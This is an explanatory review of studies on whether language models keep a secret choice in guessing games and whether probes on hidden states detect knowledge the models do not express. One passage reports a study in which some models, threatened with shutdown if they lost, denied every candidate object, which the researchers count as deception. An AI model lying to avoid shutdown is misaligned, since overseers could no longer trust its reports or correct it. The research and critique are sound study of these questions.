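In their Yes-No game, Huang and colleagues asked models to think of an object and answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The comparisons came from rankings of 60 objects by volume, length, weight, density and hardness. Each model played 200 trials, and each trial ended after 250 questions or once no object could fit all the answers. A model would fail, for example, if it said its object was heavier than an elephant and also lighter than a cat.

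Huang and colleagues reason that a player with a fixed object in mind needs only one comparison per question, however long the game lasts. Without one, the player has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of trials, and contradictions appeared after about 75 questions on average. GPT-4o-mini never did, and it contradicted itself after about 41 questions on average.

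They then told GPT-4o the object at every step, so it no longer had to remember anything. If its contradictions came mainly from having no object, they should have largely disappeared. Instead, failures fell only from 173 to 158 out of 200 trials. Giving it the correct rankings as well reduced them to 145. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the main difficulty is keeping an object in mind, but most of the failures remained even when GPT-4o was given both the object and the rankings. Contradictions are therefore weak evidence that a model had no object.

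Some questions may also have had no clear answer. When GPT-4o knew the object, questions about density and hardness accounted for 90 of its 158 failures, compared with 53 of 173 when it didn't. A car is made of steel, glass and rubber, so even a careful person might give inconsistent answers about whether it is harder than a brick.

Consistent answers are equally weak evidence that a model did have an object in mind. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) tested three of Google's Gemini 2.0 models on shorter games, with up to 20 questions about a secret word from a list of 80 to 100. The models avoided contradiction in between 82.5 and 95.5 percent of games. They could have done so without choosing a word, because their earlier answers were all in the conversation and each new answer only had to fit them.

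Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track the secret during the game. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which of ten options the model had selected, then continued the original game without that question. At temperature 0, GPT-4o changed the target it named on 43 percent of turns when the options were numbers and 23 percent when they were objects. It named a new target at least once in every game, yet another model acting as judge found no contradictions in GPT-4o's visible answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number after every turn.

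Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal belief about its target. Shkolnikov objects that the model may never have chosen a target. Each copy of the conversation contains new text and a new question, so the model could construct a new answer each time. Shkolnikov's experiments support this reading. Repeated questions produced similar drift when the prompt only told the model to choose, and almost none when the prompt stated the choice.

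Luo and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its later answers close to its first one, which reduced changes from 37 to 14 percent of turns. But a model can learn to construct the same answer repeatedly, so the greater stability doesn't show that the model chose a target at the start.

### Giving the model somewhere to keep its choice

Baldelli and colleagues tested models with private working memory, meaning text that the model can consult on later turns but the user can't see. After four turns of Hangman, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fitted the game so far, and one of them was the revealed word. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word, reject the other four, and not have given its word away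 earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| What the model could consult | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation and all its past reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Conversation and short private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

In the version with notes, a separate step rewrote the notes after each reply, typically including the secret word. Four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve information from the conversation, passed between 0 and 14 percent of games. They saved details such as the letters guessed, but not the word, because it had never appeared in the conversation.

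Private notes helped less consistently when the model played a patient with a secret illness and a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. GPT-OSS-120B passed 96 percent of these games with notes and 26 percent without. Qwen3-32B passed only 18 percent even with notes, probably largely because it tended to name the illness during the conversation.

The large improvement in Hangman is good evidence that the models could play consistently once they had a word recorded in their notes. It's also evidence that they usually had no settled word without the notes, since otherwise the notes should have made less difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the notes also remind the models to stick to the same word.

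However, a model can pass some memory tasks without making an early choice. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, the model is told to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then follow instructions to rearrange and discard them. It sets one number aside along the way, and if it follows the instructions correctly, the last number left will match that one. Most models that answered without written reasoning produced a match in under 6 percent of 150 trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so every time. But DeepSeek-R1 could have made up four numbers when it reached the final question and worked through all the instructions then.

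Whether the model has a recorded choice also affects how to interpret a denial. Without notes, GPT-OSS-20B typically rejected every candidate, including the one it had revealed in another branch, but it wasn't concealing a secret if it never had one. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test but required the model to write down its selected object with every reply. None of the three models tested denied every object under the ordinary rules. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42 percent of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27 percent, while GPT-4o never did.

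Marioriyad and colleagues count these denials as deception, and they have a better case because the conversation contained a choice that the model could deny. But the model wrote the object again with each reply, so it could have switched from apple to pear in the branch that asked about the apple, and to banana in the branch that asked about the pear. A researcher would need to check that the written object stayed the same in every branch before concluding that the model had lied about it.

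A more direct test would look for the choice in the hidden states before anyone asks about it. A researcher could train a probe on the hidden states at "DONE" to predict which option the model will later name, using many different lists of options because repeating one prompt would produce the same states each time. Even a successful probe might only detect which option is first on the list, and the model could be likely to name that option later without having chosen it beforehand. To test for a choice, the researcher could replace the component linked to one option with the component linked to another, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years. If the model had chosen an option, the replacement should change both the object it reveals and its yes-or-no answers.

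## What probes find in hidden states

Facts are easier to probe for than secret choices, because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. Suppose a model says Barack Obama was born on May 12, 1961. A researcher can still train a probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, then use it to check whether the model's hidden states favour the correct date, August 4, over May 12.

### Building a correctness probe

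The researcher first collects questions with candidate answers and labels each pair as correct or incorrect. The model processes each pair, and the researcher copies the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. Call this vector h. A linear probe has one weight for every number in h. It multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the products and a constant b to get a score

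s = w·h + b,

which it turns into a probability that the answer is correct, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights and the constant until correct pairs tend to get high probabilities and incorrect pairs low ones.

The researcher then tests the probe on new questions, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and a probe can therefore fit a few thousand training examples almost perfectly, whatever their labels. One probe in *Inside-Out*, the study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues, classified 99.9 percent of its training pairs correctly but only 64 percent of its test pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

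What a probe can detect depends on which token's hidden state it reads. At the end of "When was Barack Obama born?", the hidden state depends only on the question, so a probe there might predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the text continues with "August 4, 1961", the later hidden states also depend on the date, so a probe on them can assess that answer.

### Spotting wrong answers

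Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. They tested two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both small open models, on ten datasets. The models answered freely, often at some length. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of the response or the question, but Orgad and colleagues probed the words that make the answer right or wrong. In a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, for instance, they would probe "Hartford".

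The table shows AUCs for the versions trained to follow instructions. The "no probe" column gives the best of several scores based on the model's output probabilities, including its judgement of its own answer.

| Model and task | No probe | Probe at end of question | Probe at end of response | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
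| Mistral, maths | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama, maths | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probing the exact answer worked best in every row, although for Llama on trivia it was only slightly better than output probabilities. Probes at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, also did fairly well. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the hidden state there reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. A probe could predict that ability from how obscure the subject is, without any information about the answer.

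The probes also generalised poorly. A probe trained on one task worked on another only when both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. It did no better than scores from output probabilities when the skills differed, as between trivia and judging whether a film review is positive. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth, but each probe may instead have partly learned cues specific to its own dataset. Either way, a high AUC on trivia is weak evidence that the same model distinguished between two essays that it graded "4 out of 5".

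### Detecting an error without knowing the answer

A probe can detect a model's errors perfectly without distinguishing the right answer from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model knows Obama's birthday but not Mark Bils's, and a probe's score reflects only how familiar the person is to the model. The probe gives 0.9 to any date proposed for Obama and 0.2 to any date proposed for Bils. If the model answers correctly for Obama and incorrectly for Bils, the probe scores the correct answer higher, for an AUC of 1. But it gives August 4 and August 5 the same score for Obama, so it provides no evidence that the model knows the day.

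Gekhman and colleagues raise this objection to studies that classify individual answers, and point out that the usual training data makes the problem more likely. When researchers train a probe on a model's own answers, most of the correct ones come from questions the model can answer, and most of the incorrect ones from questions it can't. The probe may then learn to recognise which questions the model can answer rather than judge whether a given answer is correct.

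Researchers can avoid this by comparing several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues used a probe on the model's hidden states to choose among 30 sampled answers, and they report that it sometimes picked the correct answer even when the model consistently generated a wrong one. *Inside-Out* makes this comparison much more systematically.

### How *Inside-Out* measures knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues call their measure of knowledge K. Over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question,

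K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A tie counts against the model. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K equals 1 and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording to save resources.

They compared a probe with three "external" scores, which use only the model's output probabilities:

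- P(a|q) is the probability that the model generates answer a to question q. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- The length-normalised version takes the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 give a product of 0.01 and a normalised score of 0.1.
- P(True) comes from showing the model the question and a proposed answer, and asking whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "correct" when the only options are "correct" and "incorrect".

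A model counts as having hidden knowledge only if the average K from an internal score, such as a probe, exceeds the average K from every possible external score by a margin too large to be due to chance. No experiment can test every external score, so any finding of hidden knowledge is relative to the ones tested.

The main experiment used about 1,700 questions for each of three models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked who someone was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which record label represented a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and normally unique. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. Another language model graded the answers. It was more than 99 percent accurate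 in human checks, although about one in eleven of the manufacturer answers it accepted was wrong.

The probe's training set consisted of 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each correct answer was paired with an incorrect one sampled at a high temperature. The model probably knew the answers to all these questions, so the probe couldn't succeed just by spotting questions the model was likely to get wrong.

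The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores for every model and question type. Its average K was 40 percent higher than the best external score's in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The relative gap was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5 percent.

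P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small largely because P(True) worked well for it. Llama's gap would have looked much larger if measured against the probability of generating the answer. The measured amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends partly on how well researchers question the model. It is also unclear whether the gap shrinks as models grow, since Qwen3-32B's gap was close to that of the much smaller Llama.

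### The Volvo B58

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma's most likely answer was "BMW". The table lists each method's scores for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | P(a\|q) | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
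| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. P(a|q) ranks the correct answer "Volvo" above every incorrect answer except "BMW", but ranks the other correct answer, "Volvo Buses", last. The correct answer ranks higher in three of the eight pairs, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces K to 2/8.

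P(True) does better, with a K of 5/8. It scores "Volvo Buses" above three incorrect answers and equal to the fourth, "BMW Group", and it scores "Volvo" above two. The probe scores both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K and K* are both 1.

The probe earned this perfect score by a small margin, giving "Volvo" a probability of 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. All six answers scored below 0.5, so a researcher using that cutoff to accept or reject answers would have rejected them all, but K depends only on their order. The word "Volvo" is also in the question, so a probe that favoured answers repeating the question's words would have done equally well here. The example illustrates the measure, but the case for hidden knowledge depends on the results for all 1,700 or so questions.

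### Answers the models never produced

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates and used the probe to score them all. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate, although the model had not generated it in any of the samples.

A stricter count gives 7.2 percent. It requires that the model never sampled a correct answer in any wording, that the probability of generating the reference answer was below 0.01, and that K* was 1. The Volvo question doesn't qualify because the model sampled "Volvo", although it never sampled "Volvo Buses".

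These figures are more surprising the more wrong candidates the reference answer had to beat. A random ranking would put it first among ten wrong answers one time in eleven. If every question without a correct sample had ten wrong answers, this would happen by chance on about 5 percent of all questions, and if each had a hundred, on about half a percent. The consistent advantage in K is better evidence, because a random ranking wouldn't produce it.

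Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. Adding the reference answer to the samples when it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32 percent. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained only one percentage point from selecting answers with the probe.

A model can gain little despite a high K because K depends on how the scorer ranks every wording of the correct answer, whereas choosing well only requires one correct answer at the top. Suppose there are two correct and three incorrect answers, which make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scorer that ranks one correct answer first and the other last orders three of the pairs correctly. A scorer that ranks an incorrect answer first, followed by both correct ones, orders four pairs correctly but chooses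 the wrong answer.

*Inside-Out* is good evidence that models store distinctions they don't express, but not that those distinctions were active during the original answer. Gekhman and colleagues put "Volvo Buses" into the text before they read the hidden state, much as a multiple-choice question supplies the options. The probe shows that Gemma processes "Volvo Buses" differently from "BMW" when it is given each answer, which leaves open whether Gemma represented "Volvo Buses" while it was generating "BMW".

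### Separate directions for knowing and saying

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked at hidden states during the model's own response. They gave seven models 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. They trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a "verbalisation" probe to predict whether the model's response treated it as solvable.

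One problem called for licence plates with two different letters but also required the letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 without mentioning the contradiction. The knowledge probe scored the response +0.72, on the unsolvable side, and the verbalisation probe scored it −2.59, on the solvable side.

Across the seven models, AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.872 for knowledge and from 0.831 to 0.937 for verbalisation. Xiros and colleagues compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarities ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, and the researchers concluded that models represent the two properties separately.

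They also found that warning a model about unsolvable problems changed the verbalisation probe's verdicts more than the knowledge probe's. When they told Gemma 4 31B that a problem was very likely unsolvable, the verbalisation verdict alone changed in 55.2 percent of cases, and the knowledge verdict alone changed in 8.4 percent. This fits their view that a model's statements can change while the information behind them stays much the same.

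The probe result doesn't establish "knowledge", though. The probe's training labels recorded whether each problem was actually solvable, so a high AUC shows that the hidden states contain information related to solvability. The model may still not have concluded that a problem was unsolvable. Llama's AUC of 0.655 is fairly weak evidence even of that information.

The cosines don't clearly show two separate representations either. The probes were trained on different labels, so their weights would differ somewhat even if the model had a single representation related to both. Noise in the weights would reduce the similarity further. A cosine of 0.255 is also much larger than expected by chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama's, usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

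The knowledge probe could also have improved its score by recognising one of the four prompts, which told the model that the problem was probably unsolvable and described the likely flaw. Xiros and colleagues used this prompt only with unsolvable problems, and they pooled the prompts when they trained and evaluated the probes. Adding the directions to hidden states changed how often the Qwen models declined to answer but had no effect on Gemma or Llama, so it is also uncertain how far the models use these directions.

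### What a request requires

Before a model begins to answer, its hidden states can also encode what kind of request the user made. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and it changes nothing.

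Choo and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of four models at the last token of each request. The probes got all three labels right on 92.5 to 94.8 percent of 920 new requests. The models themselves got all three right 54 to 69 percent of the time when given the definitions and four worked examples. Llama's probe was right and the labels Llama stated were wrong on 29.6 percent of requests, while the reverse happened on 3.6 percent.

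This comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given four. Some of the labels also follow rules that are hard to learn from a few examples. For example, "Find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user obviously intends to book one. A model could understand a request and still mislabel it under the researchers' rules.

Simple text classifiers help show how much of the gap comes from the extra training. Choo and colleagues trained three on the same 1,600 requests, without using the four models' hidden states, and the classifiers reached 83 to 86 percent. For Llama, the best one closed 18 of the 26 percentage points between the model's stated labels and the probe. Closing most of that gap therefore didn't require information from Llama's hidden states, and the probe's real advantage on this test was about 8 points.

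The hidden states had a clearer advantage when the wording was misleading. One request described a report titled "Current Stock", gave the number of cables it listed, and asked for that number. The request contains the answer, although the title suggests a need to check live inventory. On 220 such requests, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58 and 62 percent, while the text classifiers scored 36 to 39 percent. The probes evidently used some surface cues, but they also detected information in the hidden states that the text classifiers missed.

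These distinctions were available before the models answered, which is better evidence that the models actively make them than a probe applied to a supplied answer would be. But the requests contained everything needed to assign the labels. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models used these distinctions to choose a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator.

### Ruling out facts the probe has learned

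A probe might learn a fact from its own training data rather than detect it in the language model. If that data includes the question "Who is Ann married to?" with the answer "Ben", the probe could learn to associate the two names. It might then identify the right answer to "Who is Ben married to?" even if the language model had never stored that fact.

Gekhman and colleagues removed people and things that appeared in both the training and test questions. They also checked that no one asked about in one set appeared as an answer in the other. They then trained other classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, or on the vectors that Qwen3-32B assigns to tokens before its first layer. These classifiers got 95.6 to 99.9 percent of the training pairs right but only 49 to 51 percent of the test pairs. The probe on the hidden states got 64 percent of the test pairs right, which is good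 evidence that it wasn't relying on remembered facts or obvious features of the wording.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check, originally for probes that identify grammatical properties such as parts of speech. The researcher gives each word a random label and uses it wherever the word appears, so "table" might always be labeled a verb. Because the labels are random, the probe has to learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

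If a probe gets 95 of 100 real labels right and 90 of 100 arbitrary labels right, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 percentage points, and it may have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. If it gets only 60 arbitrary labels right, its selectivity is 35 points, and memorisation is a much less plausible explanation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that were about equally accurate at identifying parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer a simple probe.

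However, low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is merely memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that got 74.5 percent of arbitrary labels right, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective method tested, but a different check in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain nothing useful for learning random labels. A hidden state that clearly identifies a word also makes that word's arbitrary label easier to learn.

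*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise the label of every known word and guess the most common label for new ones. A probe could do this well and still need real information from the hidden state to identify parts of speech in context.

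Arbitrary labels are also less useful for a correctness probe like the one in *Inside-Out*. They work for parts of speech because the same words appear in training and testing. If every test question is about new people and products, the probe can't score well by memorising labels, though it could still rely on general cues, such as a tendency for correct answers to be shorter.

A control can instead target a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising their position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls'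 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position alone can't explain. For a correctness probe, a researcher could similarly compare only answers of the same length.

### Choosing layers and comparing scores

Researchers usually train a probe for every layer and report the best one, whose score may be high by chance. Suppose 32 probes have learned nothing, and a researcher tests each on 100 cases with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If their results were independent, the best would typically score about 60 percent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, as Gekhman, Orgad, Choo and their colleagues all did. Xiros and colleagues appear to have used the same set for both, which may have slightly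 raised their AUCs.

A sound probe can still mislead if its score is compared with a different kind of measure. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, encodes rare facts with 84 percent "separability" but expresses them only 54 percent of the time. The 54 percent is accuracy on four-option questions, while the 84 percent is the average probability that a probe gave to correct answers. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.84 would get the same 84 percent, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

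Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers aren't directly comparable, and rely on rankings instead. In their results, the 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 92 percent of questions about common subjects and 68 percent of those about subjects that appeared only once in its training data. Yet the average probe score was 72 percent for the common subjects and 84 percent for the rare ones. If the probe score measured how well the model knew a fact, it should have been higher for the common subjects.

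## Distinctions already present in the output probabilities

Researchers can sometimes use output probabilities, without a probe, to find a distinction that a model's answers leave out. A model may answer "yes" to two questions but give "yes" a different probability each time. Anyone who can see the probabilities can check whether the differences track something real, such as which of two conclusions is valid.

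The model computes its output probabilities before anyone asks a follow-up question, so a distinction found in them was active when the model gave its short answer.

### A model that always answered YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, on logical deduction. They used 600 arguments, built from 30 logical structures and 20 topics. For each argument, they gave the model the premises and a conclusion and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. They did this once with the valid conclusion and once with a version made invalid by a single change of meaning, usually from a positive statement to a negative one or the reverse.

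The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. It still answered YES every time when the two options were reversed, and it accepted another 503 invalid conclusions generated with fixed rules.

The margin (the YES logit minus the NO logit) was much more informative. It ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on the hidden states reached 0.964 on logical structures that were not in its training data.

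Greedy decoding only checks which side of a threshold the margin is on, so a model can rank conclusions well and still give them all the same answer. When YES and NO are the only options, the threshold is zero, and the model outputs YES for any positive margin. The table shows four invented conclusions, first with margins centred on zero and then with 3 added to every margin.

| Conclusion | Original margin | Probability of YES | Answer | Margin plus 3 | Probability of YES | Answer |
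|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, A | 1.0 | 73% | YES | 4.0 | 98% | YES |
| Valid, B | 0.5 | 62% | YES | 3.5 | 97% | YES |
| Invalid, C | −0.5 | 38% | NO | 2.5 | 92% | YES |
| Invalid, D | −1.0 | 27% | NO | 2.0 | 88% | YES |

The offset of 3 makes every answer YES but doesn't change the order of the margins, so the AUC is 1 with or without it. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would restore the correct answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, every margin was above zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

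Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent by changing only the threshold for counting a conclusion as valid. They chose the threshold using 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The chosen threshold was about 2.93, which means a conclusion counts as valid only if YES gets at least 95 percent of the combined probability of YES and NO.

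Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Estimating the offset by replacing the real content with placeholders reached only 55.9 percent. The model's output probabilities therefore contained the ranking, but the researchers had to supply information about where to set the threshold. It is fair to say that the model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions, but less clear that it judged any particular conclusion to be invalid.

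Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect to moving the threshold. The average margin fell to almost zero and accuracy rose to 82 percent, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly recentred the margins. The examples probably also changed the order of the margins, since the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79, and a pure shift would have given 1. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90 percent. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably created some distinctions that the first answer lacked.

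The offset also explains much of the effect of rewording a question. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero relative to its spread, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' guessing game, the models that said "no" to almost every number may have had an offset in the other direction, but that is untested.

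Some other failures came from reversed labels, which no change of threshold can correct. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the labels the wrong way round.

### Larger models

The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared in larger models, as the table shows.

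| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free responses because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Forcing it to choose YES or NO raises its accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, just as much as using the fitted threshold does. Only the smallest of these three models had a serious threshold problem on this task.

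The gap of 0.076 between probe and margin in the smallest model may also overstate what the model failed to express. The probe was trained on more than a thousand labelled conclusions, while the margin comes from the model without any extra training. Some of the probe's advantage could come from learning features common to the researchers' invalid conclusions.

### Controls for plausible wording

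Villuri and colleagues tested for such cues with a candidate-only baseline, a probe trained on hidden states from prompts that contained the conclusion but not the premises. Whether a conclusion follows depends on the premises, so this probe could succeed only by using cues in the conclusion itself. It still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included.

Much of the original result could therefore reflect plausibility rather than logic. Negated conclusions were especially easy to detect, and the candidate-only probe reached an AUC of 0.933 on them without the premises. When the invalid conclusion instead swapped who did what, that probe's AUC fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises still reached 0.915. The swapped conclusions are much better evidence that the model was using the premises, although they make up a small share of the conclusions.

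They then built a maze task in which plausible wording couldn't help. An ant starts at the origin and follows moves such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another route with the same number of moves, so correct and incorrect positions were equally common overall, and the candidate-only probe scored exactly 0.5.

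Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so both were only slightly above chance. On routes of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Qwen3-1.7B answered with 52.5 percent accuracy on the maze task, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised accuracy to 70.9 percent. This is cleaner evidence of a threshold problem than the logic task provides, because the stated position alone carries no information about the correct answer.

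### Diagnosing an uninformative answer

Comparing the margin (the difference between the YES and NO logits) with the probe helps explain why a model's answers fail to separate two kinds of case. If the margin separates them well, the model is *miscalibrated*, and changing the threshold should help. If the margin is near chance but the probe does well, the distinction is *concealed*, meaning that it is present in the hidden states but not in the margin. Villuri and colleagues use "concealed" without implying that the model intends to hide anything. If both are near chance, the distinction is *not detected*.

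A linear probe can miss information that is encoded in a more complicated way, so a distinction it doesn't detect may still be present. The categories also overlap. The result on short maze routes is partly a case of concealment, because more than half of the probe's advantage over chance was missing from the margin. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, which fits their logic results but not the maze result.

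### When the model writes its own answer

A probe can draw on more information when the model writes its own conclusion than when it judges one supplied by researchers. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and trained probes to predict whether those conclusions were correct. They compared the probes with a simple classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

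The simple classifier matched or beat the probes. With answers labelled by keyword matching, it reached an AUC of 0.870 on new material, compared with 0.856 for the probe. When two leading language models instead graded the 4B model's answers under a strict definition of correctness, the classifier reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models' wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, so an observer could spot many errors without looking inside the model.

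Keyword matching also made the probes look better than they were. An answer's length and wording affect how many keywords it contains, so a probe can predict the label from those features without detecting whether the answer is correct. The stricter grading reduced the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7 to 5.5 percent.

The hidden states may still have contained information about correctness, but the probes' success can't establish that they did. The problem is probably less serious when every answer is a short name or date, because a wrong date looks much like a right one.

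### What this means for hidden knowledge

The challenge is strongest for studies that compare a probe with the answers a model outputs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) reports that probes trained to identify the right option were consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. A model that favours one option regardless of the question could produce some of that gap, even if its probabilities ranked the questions well. The same applies to Choo and colleagues' comparison of probes with the labels models stated for each request.

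*Inside-Out* is much less vulnerable to this objection because Gekhman and colleagues already compared their probe with output probabilities, including P(True), which depends only on the margin between "correct" and "incorrect". Their measure, K, depends only on the order of the answers. Adding the same amount to every margin wouldn't change that order, so a constant offset can't explain why the probe did better.

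The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. *Inside-Out* tested factual recall, while Villuri and colleagues gave the model all the premises it needed. Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the largest gap in *Inside-Out* was in Gemma 2 9B, slightly larger than the 8B model whose probe and margin were nearly equal on the logic task.

Two methods with similar AUCs can also differ in ways that matter in practice. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve maths problems and then judge their own solutions. They compared the probability of YES in that judgement with a probe on internal activations from the same prompt. When review was limited to the 5 percent of solutions that each method scored lowest, the probe caught more of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to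 22.5 percentage points.

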